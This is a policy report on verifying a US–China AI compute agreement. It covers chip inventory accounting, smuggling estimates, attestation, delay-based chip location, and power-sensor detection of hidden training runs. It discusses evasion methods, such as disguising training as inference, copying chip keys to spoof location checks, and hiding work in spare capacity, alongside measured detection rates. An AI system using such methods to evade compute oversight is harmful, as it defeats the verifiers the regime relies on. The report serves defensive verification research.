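Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach partly because a modest AI data centre is hard to notice. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts in 2024. Computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so an equally powerful cluster built three years later would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

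Inspectors would be looking only for AI chips, but a search for data centres would also take them into many buildings that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity in 2024 went to other work. AI's share has grown since, which weakens the point a little. But some of those buildings run governments' classified networks, and no government will want foreigners inside.

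They also argue that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories needed to make the processors. They would still watch data-centre construction. Many verification methods, they add, work only if nobody can produce chips in secret, which is a demanding condition.

### From design to disposal

Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. A regime needs records from only a few of these. It has to count the chips where counting is easy and then track them.

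American companies design most of the AI chips sold outside China. The largest are Nvidia, AMD and Google, which develops its TPU chips with Broadcom. A designer knows how many chips it has ordered and how fast each type is, and both figures are needed to convert a count of different chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, double that of the quarter before. Google installs many TPUs in its own data centres, so a regime that relied on sales records would miss them.

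Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet type used for the most advanced chips. It knows where it delivered each machine and sends engineers to service it. ASML's records could show which factories can make such chips, but not how many they have made.

TSMC of Taiwan dominates the next stage, fabrication, with a share of about 90%. Its main competitors are Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. A factory records how many wafers (discs of silicon) it processes for each customer and how many working dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of processors) it gets from them. These records are good for tracking quantity but less reliable for tracing who ends up with the product. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by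 TSMC, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the die for another customer.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. An H100 uses five working stacks, so memory shipments give a separate estimate of how many chips could have been made. If the memory makers delivered enough for 1.1 million chips but the chip makers reported one million, the difference would need an explanation, which might be innocent, such as stacks waiting in a warehouse.

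Packaging, almost all of which is done in Taiwan, joins the processor to its memory. This is probably the best stage at which to count chips, because each chip is complete for the first time, the plant tests it, and it can carry a serial number that inspectors will later look for in a rack. If a regime could get only one record from the whole foreign supply chain, it should ask for the list of chips that passed this test.

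Assemblers then build the chips into servers. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are Taiwanese companies with factories in several countries, and Supermicro and Dell are American. An assembler can record which chips went into each server and where it sent the server. After that, the chips are harder to trace. Tavenner (2026) explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. Customs offices record the value and type of a shipment, but usually not the serial numbers of the items inside.

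No common register covers resold chips. Scher and Thiergart wanted governments to start tracking resold H100s in 2025, well before any agreement. They also suggested tax incentives for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres, so that inspectors would have fewer owners to visit. A regime could require both seller and buyer to report each transfer, much as many countries do for cars.

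Chip disposal is easy to overlook. If 3% of a stock of 10 million chips failed each year, operators would discard 300,000 chips annually. A regime that relied on the operators' word would not know whether those chips still worked. Inspectors would need to read the serial numbers and see the chips destroyed, which is a job for the host state and its recyclers rather than for Taiwan.

### Chips that China makes for itself

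None of these foreign records covers chips that Huawei designs and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes in China. Outsiders disagree about how many of these chips there are. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei was reportedly aiming for 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the American under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000. Even if each chip were only half as fast as an H100, the difference of 200,000 chips would equal 100,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in a month.

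Estimates of China's total are even less precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so some of the uncertainty is about chips outside China.

Foreign suppliers know something about Chinese factories because those factories use Dutch, Japanese and American machines. But suppliers can only infer from the machines what a factory could produce, not what it does produce. Suppose a factory puts 1,000 wafers a month into AI chips, each wafer has room for 80 dies, and each processor needs two dies. If 40% of the dies work, the factory makes 192,000 processors a year. If 60% work, it makes 288,000. An outsider who knew the exact number of wafers, but not the share of working dies, could be wrong by almost 100,000 processors a year. In practice,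 outsiders don't know the number of wafers either, because the same production lines can also make phone chips.

This indirect evidence will probably become scarcer. *The Chip of the Iceberg* (EMC², 2026) reports that China is building its own lithography machine, and Chinese companies are trying to replace imported memory. Outsiders can also estimate the computing capacity of a large site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such estimates help to locate some of the chips, but they do not show how many the factories have made.

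Only China can supply a usable count of the chips it makes, and the other side would want inspectors at Chinese packaging plants to confirm it. China also has little reason to trust figures from Taiwanese factories and American designers, so each side would have to admit the other's inspectors to its chip industry. Chipmakers closely guard the share of dies that work as a commercial secret, but inspectors could protect most of it by counting only finished chips as they leave the plant.

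### The account

A regime can bring the records together in one sum:

Unaccounted chips = opening stock + production − verified destruction − chips located by inspection

The opening stock is all the chips that existed when the agreement began. Suppose it was 8 million H100-equivalents, factories have since made 2.2 million more, and inspectors have watched 200,000 being destroyed. There should then be 10 million in the world. If inspectors have located 9.85 million, or 98.5%, 150,000 are missing.

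The 98.5% figure comes from Plan A, a proposal for an American–Chinese deal to slow the approach to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the two countries reach agreement in 2029, and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. A news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), reports that the regime would track 98.5% of chips, using audited sites. The regime is hypothetical, and nobody has achieved anything like that figure. *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's supporting documents, describes its modelling of covert projects as a best guess and notes that members of the team had different intuitions about it.

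With a world stock of 10 million chips, 98.5% coverage leaves 150,000 missing. If somebody gathered those chips and ran them at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in 19 to 20 days. The other entries in this table use the same world stock and the same time formula as before.

| Share located | Missing H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
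| 95% | 500,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months |
| 98.5% | 150,000 | 2 days | 19–20 days | 195 days |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |

For a secret run of 10^26 FLOP to take at least a year, the number of missing chips must stay below the ceiling of about 8,000 calculated earlier. That means locating 99.92% of this stock. Plan A estimates that the unmonitored share of the world's compute might be as low as 0.1%, the optimistic end of its 80% confidence interval, which would nearly meet this requirement. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, locating 99.2% would be enough for the same delay.

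The true stock is also larger than 10 million and growing. ChinaTalk cites a cumulative total of 20 million from Epoch AI. At that size, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000 chips, and the run would take less than ten days. As the stock grows, a fixed percentage allows more hidden compute every year. An agreement should therefore set the allowance as a number of H100-equivalents, which means the percentage of chips that must be accounted for will keep rising.

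Inspectors can count the chips in front of them precisely, but somebody has to estimate the opening stock, the first term of the sum. A 2% error in an opening stock of 8 million is 160,000 chips, which is more than the shortfall in the example. The regime might then report 150,000 missing chips when none were missing, or when 310,000 were.

Outsiders currently estimate the number of AI chips from sales revenue. Epoch AI takes the revenue that Nvidia reports from AI computing each quarter, estimates how it divides among chip models, and uses estimated prices to convert it into units. It checked the result against Nvidia's statement that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. Counting a Blackwell as about 2.3 H100s, that makes nearly 11 million H100-equivalents from one company. Revenue is good enough to show the trend, but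 for a treaty, Nvidia and the other chip companies would need to provide serial numbers going back several years, before the older chips change hands again.

Serial numbers also make the shortfall easier to interpret. Inspectors at a nuclear plant may know that some plutonium is missing without knowing which batch it came from, because plutonium is a bulk material. Chips are separate objects, so each can be traced by its serial number. If the 150,000 missing chips came from thousands of owners who had each lost track of a few, most are probably broken or in storage. If 50,000 of them had all gone to the same reseller, investigators would know where to start. A Verifier should worry far more about the second case, which the total alone cannot distinguish from the first.

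Chip accounting can therefore put an upper bound on hidden compute, but it cannot show that there is none. It works best together with the other methods. Satellites would have a good chance of finding 150,000 H100s in one place, because the chips would need about 200 megawatts of power. The same chips would be much harder to find if they were scattered in small groups, and the Verifier would depend on informants and intelligence to notice that somebody was using them together.

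### What smuggling reveals about existing records

American export controls have already been an involuntary test of chip tracking. They legally require the companies to know their customers, and a government with large intelligence services enforces them, yet large numbers of chips have still been diverted.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. One of its two methods starts from the export side and adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 in all, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for most of these. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and journalists have found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI discounts the total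 for allegations that may be wrong and chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators have detected about a quarter of the trade. The resulting median is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of grey-market dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own imports, giving a median of 700,000 chips. The two results agree fairly well, but both rest on very uncertain assumptions. According to Epoch AI, for example, the detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The combined 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips, reflects this uncertainty better than either median.

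Earlier estimates were lower, partly because they covered less time. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from that work, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Direct evidence from documents gives far smaller numbers. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Trade data showed another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and the mainland. Kondi says these findings almost certainly understate the trade, because they include only chips that the documents name. Such records help identify who is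 involved and which routes they use, but they can't support an estimate of the total.

The accounting sum can also be applied to a single company, such as Megaspeed. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only some 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. The discrepancy came to light because someone compared import records with the chips at those sites. Nobody has proved where the missing chips are, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none went to China. Most are a newer and faster model than the H100, so Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three-quarters of the shortfall in the worked example.

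A regime should not leave the comparison to the supplier and its government. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the US Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau in charge. The department restricted American exports to the company only on 23 November 2026, after the matter had become a scandal. A technical secretariat that received the serial numbers directly could have raised the question without waiting for the US government to pursue it.

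Some chips outside data centres are in storage and have not been smuggled. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. An H200 has the same computing speed as an H100, so this stockpile is four times the shortfall in the example. Inspectors who visited only data centres would count all of these chips as missing, so the inventory has to include warehouses and ports.

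Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice what Plan A would reportedly allow to go untracked. A future agreement might do somewhat better than this comparison suggests, because China would be a Party to it, whereas China opposes the export controls. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so their owners have less reason to hide them from Beijing than from Washington. Beijing could declare the chips, which would then count as located. The United States would probably first have to promise not to use the declarations to prosecute the suppliers or reclaim the chips. American politicians would find this amnesty awkward to defend, but without it the initial inventory would be missing several hundred thousand chips.

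### Which supplier states a regime cannot do without

A supplier state must take part if its records are the only way to count some of the chips. Records from several stages of the supply chain cover the same chips, so not every state in the chain needs to take part.

| State | What it can provide | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Output of its own factories; declaration of smuggled chips | Nothing adequate |
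| Taiwan | Count of finished chips made outside China | Designers' order records, checked against memory shipments, with a larger error |
| United States | Designers' orders, chip speeds and sales | Taiwanese counts for quantity; little for the first buyer |
| South Korea | Memory shipments | Taiwanese packaging records, while these cover nearly all chips |
| Netherlands | Location of advanced lithography machines | Records of other toolmakers; satellite images of factories |
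| Singapore, Malaysia and other trading centres | Resale and re-export | Finding the chip at its destination |

China and the United States would be Parties in Daley's agreement, so Taiwan is the hardest case. The United States could manage without Taiwanese records because it can demand the order books of Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. China could not rely on those order books, since they would come from companies under its rival's authority. South Korean memory data would give China an independent check, but a rough one, and even a 2% error is too large for an allowance of 1.5%. China therefore needs Taiwan's cooperation to have the confidence that the example assumes. China would oppose Taiwan signing as a state, but that would not be necessary. TSMC and the packaging companies could supply the lists as participants, provided that Taiwan's government allowed it and admitted someone to check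 them.

Records from the Netherlands add little to a count of chips, but they help to rule out an undeclared new factory. Other governments would probably notice such a factory without Dutch help, because an advanced one costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. South Korea is a useful check today and would become indispensable if Samsung won a large share of AI chip production and packaged the chips itself.

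Chip production can spread in two ways. When TSMC builds factories abroad, as it has in Arizona, another state has to admit inspectors, but the same company still keeps the records. When a new company masters the whole process using machines and memory from its own country, the regime loses every outside check on that company's output at once. This is most likely to happen in China. Rhodium Group finds that with strict enforcement of US controls, the American stock of compute in 2030 would be 17 times what Chinese companies can use if China's chip production grows slowly, and 5 times if it grows fast. According to its news summary, Plan A assumes it will take about ten years for untrackable compute to become feasible.

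Growth in Chinese production alone could use up the margin for error. If China made a tenth of the world's AI compute, a 10% error in counting its output would be 1% of the world total, which is within an allowance of 1.5%. If China made a fifth, the same error would be 2% of the total, and the regime would miss its target even if its members knew the location of every chip made elsewhere.

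## Chip vendors and hardware that reports on its own use

A complete inventory would show a Verifier where the chips are, but not what they are computing. Hardware mechanisms can provide evidence of both. Some are built into the chip (on-chip), and others are separate devices attached outside it (off-chip). Vendors, the companies that design AI chips, control the on-chip mechanisms almost completely. Other manufacturers can build off-chip devices, so how much a regime needs vendors depends largely on how well those devices work.

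Baker and colleagues treat on-chip features, network taps and physical sensors as three separate layers, any of which could eventually verify compliance by itself. They warn that a state could probably evade all three until researchers solve many engineering problems. The work so far consists of some commercial security features, a handful of laboratory measurements and a few pilots.

### What only the vendor can do

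Only Nvidia can change the design of an Nvidia chip. If a regime wanted chips to keep a protected log of their work and the existing circuits could not do this, the vendor would have to add the feature and owners would have to wait for the next generation of chips.

Updates to firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip's basic functions, can make some changes to existing chips. But a modern AI chip accepts only firmware that the vendor has digitally signed with a secret key. A government that had the chips in its own building and good engineers would still need the vendor to sign its monitoring firmware.

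The vendor also keeps the records that link each chip's cryptographic identity to a serial number, and only the vendor can let others inspect the design. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a finished chip and comparing its layout with the design code, which only the vendor has. They list this as an unsolved research problem.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI chips for their own data centres, so the vendor and the operator are the same company. If a Google TPU signed a report on its own activity, the key used to authenticate it would belong to the company under inspection, and the Verifier would have little more than Google's word that the report was true. The Verifier could ask for an independent body to hold the keys, or for a second key that technicians install while it watches. Broadcom already ships so many TPUs that the problem is too large to leave for later.

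Huawei and other Chinese vendors hold the cryptographic keys for their own chips. In Daley's agreement, the United States would receive reports signed by Huawei chips, and China would receive reports signed by Nvidia chips. Each side would have reason to doubt the other's vendor. If Huawei stayed out, neither Nvidia nor the American government could take its place, because they cannot issue firmware for Huawei's chips.

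### From secure boot to a signed report

When a chip starts, a small program built permanently into its circuits checks the vendor's signature on the firmware and halts if the signature is wrong. The firmware then checks the next layer of software in the same way. This process, called secure boot, gives a Verifier some assurance that nobody has replaced the chip's basic software. It does not show what job the chip goes on to run.

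Attestation gives that assurance to someone outside the building. The Verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip combines it with a digital fingerprint of its firmware and settings, then signs the result with its own secret key. The Verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the vendor and learns which chip replied and what firmware it was running. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old reply as a fresh one.

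To confirm the origin of a model, the Verifier also needs to know which job ran. Baker and colleagues envisage chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. It is hard to establish what code ran, and where the model and data were in memory, when the operator may be trying to hide both, and nobody has yet built a protocol that does this reliably.

Confidential computing would let the Verifier check such a log without reading it. The processor runs code in a protected area where the machine's operator cannot see the data. An agreed checking program could examine a developer's records there and release only a yes or no. Confidential computing can also protect secrets during model tests. Both sides must still trust the processor, and therefore the company that designed it.

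Baker and colleagues think on-chip mechanisms could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but insecure chips may need replacing first. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the improved design, older chips would make up 40% of the stock after one year and 16% after two. But the number of older chips would fall only as they failed, so if there were 20 million H100-equivalents at the changeover, nearly 20 million would remain two years later.

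### Measuring how far away a chip is

Attestation can also help to locate a chip. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance d between them must satisfy

d ≤ c·t/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, and t is the time for the round trip. The division by two allows for the journey out and back. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 300,000 × 0.01 / 2, or 1,500 km. A circle of that size around Singapore covers peninsular Malaysia and stops well short of mainland China.

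The formula gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance, so officials can rule out locations beyond it, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The chip will be closer than the limit because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the radius. Using several servers narrows the area to the overlap between their circles, but the method would still struggle to distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, which share a border.

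Satellite positioning would be more precise, but GPS signals often cannot penetrate the walls of a data centre and are not secure enough against forgery, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems confirm one another's presence. This would show that a group of machines was still together without revealing where it was.

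The delay check works only if each chip's key stays secret. The landmark server measures the distance to whatever device signs the reply. If somebody copied a chip's key, another device could reply in its place, and the server would accurately measure the distance to the wrong machine. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by small differences in the hardware itself, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A regime would need the same accuracy across millions of chips, even as they age and change temperature.

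Cost is not much of an obstacle. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000, so the system would cost less than 32 of them.

If a chip replies from the expected region, the inventory can list it as located instead of missing, without a visit. This would be particularly useful after a resale, when paper records are weakest. The check cannot show whether the chip is in its declared building or across the road, and it gives no information about the job the chip is running. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that the check reveals little about chips in transit or storage. It would not have helped with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong warehouses. IAPS suggests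 using reply delay as a first check, then sending inspectors or checking by video when a result looks wrong.

### Taps, sensors and recomputed work

A network tap sits on the cables between chips and records their traffic, or fingerprints of it, for comparison with the declared work. Baker and colleagues say that some taps could work with existing chips, but that the strongest need redesigned hardware beside the chip. A tap's position matters as much as its quality, because it cannot detect calculations that stay within a group of chips behind it.

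Sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as the electric current flowing into a chip. A Verifier can own the sensor, seal it and compare its readings with those the declared work should have produced. The operator cannot falsify these readings through software, though it might be able to falsify measurements that the chip itself reports.

Recomputation tests whether declared work took place. The operator declares the code, inputs and settings of each job, and network taps record fingerprints of the traffic while the job runs. The Verifier later picks pieces of the work at random, and trusted machines rerun them to see whether the results agree. Harack and colleagues propose doing such private calculations in a mutually verified data centre, whose hardware, software and security both sides would have checked.

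The Verifier may need to rerun only a small sample of the declared work. Suppose the operator of a site with 20,000 H100s declared 90 days of ordinary customer service but had spent 1.6% of its chip-hours on a secret run of 10^24 FLOP. If the Verifier picked 186 pieces of the declared work at random, it would have a 95% chance of including at least one false piece, by the same sampling formula that inspectors use to count chips. If each piece were an hour's work on an eight-chip server, one trusted server could rerun them all in eight days. Rerunning samples from a large training run would take more servers, because the model would not fit on one.

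This calculation assumes that some declared hours are entirely false. If a hidden job used capacity that the declared work left spare, the declared results would be correct, so the samples would pass. Baker and colleagues therefore combine recomputation with a sensor-based estimate of how much the chips computed in total.

| Mechanism | Use with existing chips | Who has to cooperate | What it leaves unseen |
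|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and attestation | Yes, where the feature is built in | Vendor, operator | Which job the chip ran |
| On-chip workload log | Partly, through new firmware; a robust version probably needs new chips | Vendor, operator | Work on chips without the feature |
| Location by signal delay | Yes, on chips with attestation | Vendor, operator, hosts of landmark servers | The exact building; chips that are switched off or offline |
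| Network tap | Yes; the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip | Operator, host state | Calculations within a group of chips |
| Power sensor | Yes | Operator, host state | The exact amount of computing |
| Recomputation | Yes | Operator, developer, trusted testing site | Work done in spare capacity |

### What the power measurements of 2026 found

A power sensor must first be able to distinguish training from other work. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp tested this on a single Nvidia H200 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They clamped a current probe around the chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models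 that were new to it.

Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, the step at which the computer changes the model's internal numbers. Power use dips briefly during this step, which does not occur in inference. Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training, using four methods to try to disguise it as inference. They tested a detector on each disguise after preparing it with examples of the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, but adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%.

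Disguise also cut the speed of training by 28–69%. If those figures held for large runs, a secret run that would otherwise take 90 days would take 125 to 293 days, giving the Verifier more time to find it.

The probe has an advantage over the chip's own measurements because the operator does not control it. Gargiulo and Kulp report that an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari reached about 98% accuracy with measurements from the chip, but only 43% against the hardest disguise. The operator controls the software that reads those measurements, so a dishonest operator could also replace them.

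A classifier of this kind has to learn from examples of forbidden work, and a new disguise may not resemble any of them. In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained software on recordings of permitted work on an H200, inference and idling, to flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In continuous use it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

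Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many if inspectors put an alarm on every chip, because a site with 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. A large training run uses many chips together, so a practical system would probably look for alarms that coincide. Kimpson's model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and ran on one chip.

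The method also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. Inspectors would notice if they left out a type of work by mistake, because the monitor would raise constant alarms. But if the operator had corrupted the recording, the monitor could silently miss hidden training. Inspectors therefore need control of the machines while they make the recording, and the operator has to grant it whether or not the vendor helps.

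A host may not accept a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) examines whether one meter on a whole facility's power supply could detect training. Large training runs alternate between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts, so the paper's software tracks it over time instead of looking for one fixed frequency.

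In simulations using a meter that took only two readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site if the software judged every five-minute recording separately. Only one of eight ways of hiding the rhythm evaded detection, and it did so in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. A full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, using this disguise took 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

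These results come from simulated power data, not a working data centre. Other kinds of work can also produce a rhythm similar to the one the meter detects. An alarm would therefore justify asking for records or recomputing a sample, but not accusing a state of breaking the agreement.

Power turns out to be much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power of a machine as

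P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations a second, r is the energy used per operation, and P₀ is the power that goes to everything else. The meter gives only P. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, so the same reading is compatible with very different amounts of computing.

The measure of this uncertainty, β, is the largest amount of hidden computing that the power reading cannot rule out, divided by the machine's full capacity for declared work. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16. β can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Several further requirements, including the ability to rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, reduced β to 0.059.

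At full speed, the 20,000-chip site could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Even with β at 0.059, it could hide up to 9 × 10^24 of them from a power meter, nine times the strictest training limit in the proposals. This estimate is rough because it applies A100 measurements to H100s and counts every operation, useful or not. It suggests that a meter can help enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP at a site of this size, but cannot enforce a limit of 10^24 without other evidence.

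### Pilots on real racks

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects that began with different parts of the problem. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of H200s. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing a model's outputs with a trusted rerun. The comparison has to tolerate small differences because two legitimate runs can round numbers differently. Amodo is also working on network traffic fingerprints, power analysis and memory wipes, and it hosted the H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp used.

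Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a testbed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the mechanisms, has technical authority over the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement is more useful to a future Verifier than a demonstration by the firm that built the device. Amodo's account describes the designs of both projects but gives no test results.

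The two pilots could show whether the equipment works in a busy rack, how much it slows the machines and how often it raises false alarms, but neither is verification between states. An agreement would also need equipment that both Chinese and American engineers accept, and Chinese chips to test it on.

### Whether to verify inference first

Starting with data centres that are allowed to run inference but not training would simplify the task. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a few crude measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, could make training impractical there while governments develop better verification. Inference does not change the model, so the operator can reload it after each wipe, but a training run would lose any progress not saved elsewhere.

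Saving progress takes time if the connection out of the building is slow. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes. Copying it over a link of one gigabit a second takes about four and a half hours, far longer than the few minutes between wipes.

Another proposed measure is to recompute outputs closely enough that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data. This matters because inference is a large part of some modern training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempted answers, and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. An operator could produce the attempts at an inference site and send them to a training site elsewhere. The proposal estimates that developers would need at least a year to find new algorithms that worked under these constraints, unless AI greatly sped up the research.

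An inference-only rule would fit a pause in training better than it fits Daley's agreement, which permits large runs if operators declare them. Checking only inference would also postpone the hardest task, which is confirming what happened in a declared training run. And a model running inference inside an AI company can do research that helps build the next model. Amodo includes this case among its sample claims, with a check that the model in use is a specific one that has passed agreed tests.

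The two approaches can be combined. The Parties could let an operator register some halls for inference only and accept the cruder checks there, while concentrating taps, recomputation and inspectors on the halls that train models. That would reduce the amount of difficult verification without prohibiting training. It would work only if the inventory was good enough to show that no large training site existed outside the regime.

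### Back doors and trade secrets

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market under American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, as well as claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It asked Nvidia for documents but published no technical evidence of a back door, a hidden means of access or control. Nvidia denied that its chips contained one.

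CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's position: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely. Even if the statement is true, a buyer has no practical way to confirm it from outside, and the vendor answers to a government that wants to monitor the buyer. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* describes reports that American officials had hidden trackers in shipments of AI chips. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the allegations. Such trackers would be separate from the chip, but the reports are unlikely to have reassured Chinese buyers about American location technology.

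The obvious remedy is to let the buyer's engineers inspect the design, but that could expose the vendor's secrets. Nvidia's design files are among its most valuable secrets, and a Chinese inspector might pass what he learned to Huawei. Huawei would have the same worry about American inspectors. American export controls cover chip technology as well as chips, so Nvidia would also need the US government's permission to show its designs to Chinese engineers.

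A separate device for verification would expose much less. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose hardware for data centres, and Baker and colleagues call for heavily vetted, open-source designs for the security features. Engineers from both sides could study a small, simple device without learning how to build a competitive AI chip. They could also dismantle a random sample from each batch. If 1% of the devices had an undisclosed change, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, although the examiners would still have to recognise the change.

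It also helps to separate observing a chip from controlling it, because a buyer may accept a device that reports a violation but refuse one that lets a foreign government stop its computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action taken through a mechanism that can also enforce the rules.

### American bills and Nvidia's software

An altered form of the American proposal that worried Beijing is close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to help verify the location of advanced chips. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a Senate version that would set a 180-day deadline for built-in location checks. The Senate version would also order a study of further features, including tamper protection and workload verification. If the government found those features appropriate, it could require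 them within two years of the study.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors brought the Supermicro case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That version allows a year and does not require location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead. She objects that owners could prepare for predictable visits, and argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice.

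Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that the bill was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill prohibits kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring one. A foreign buyer's lawyer would notice that a vendor could still add a kill switch voluntarily or under another law.

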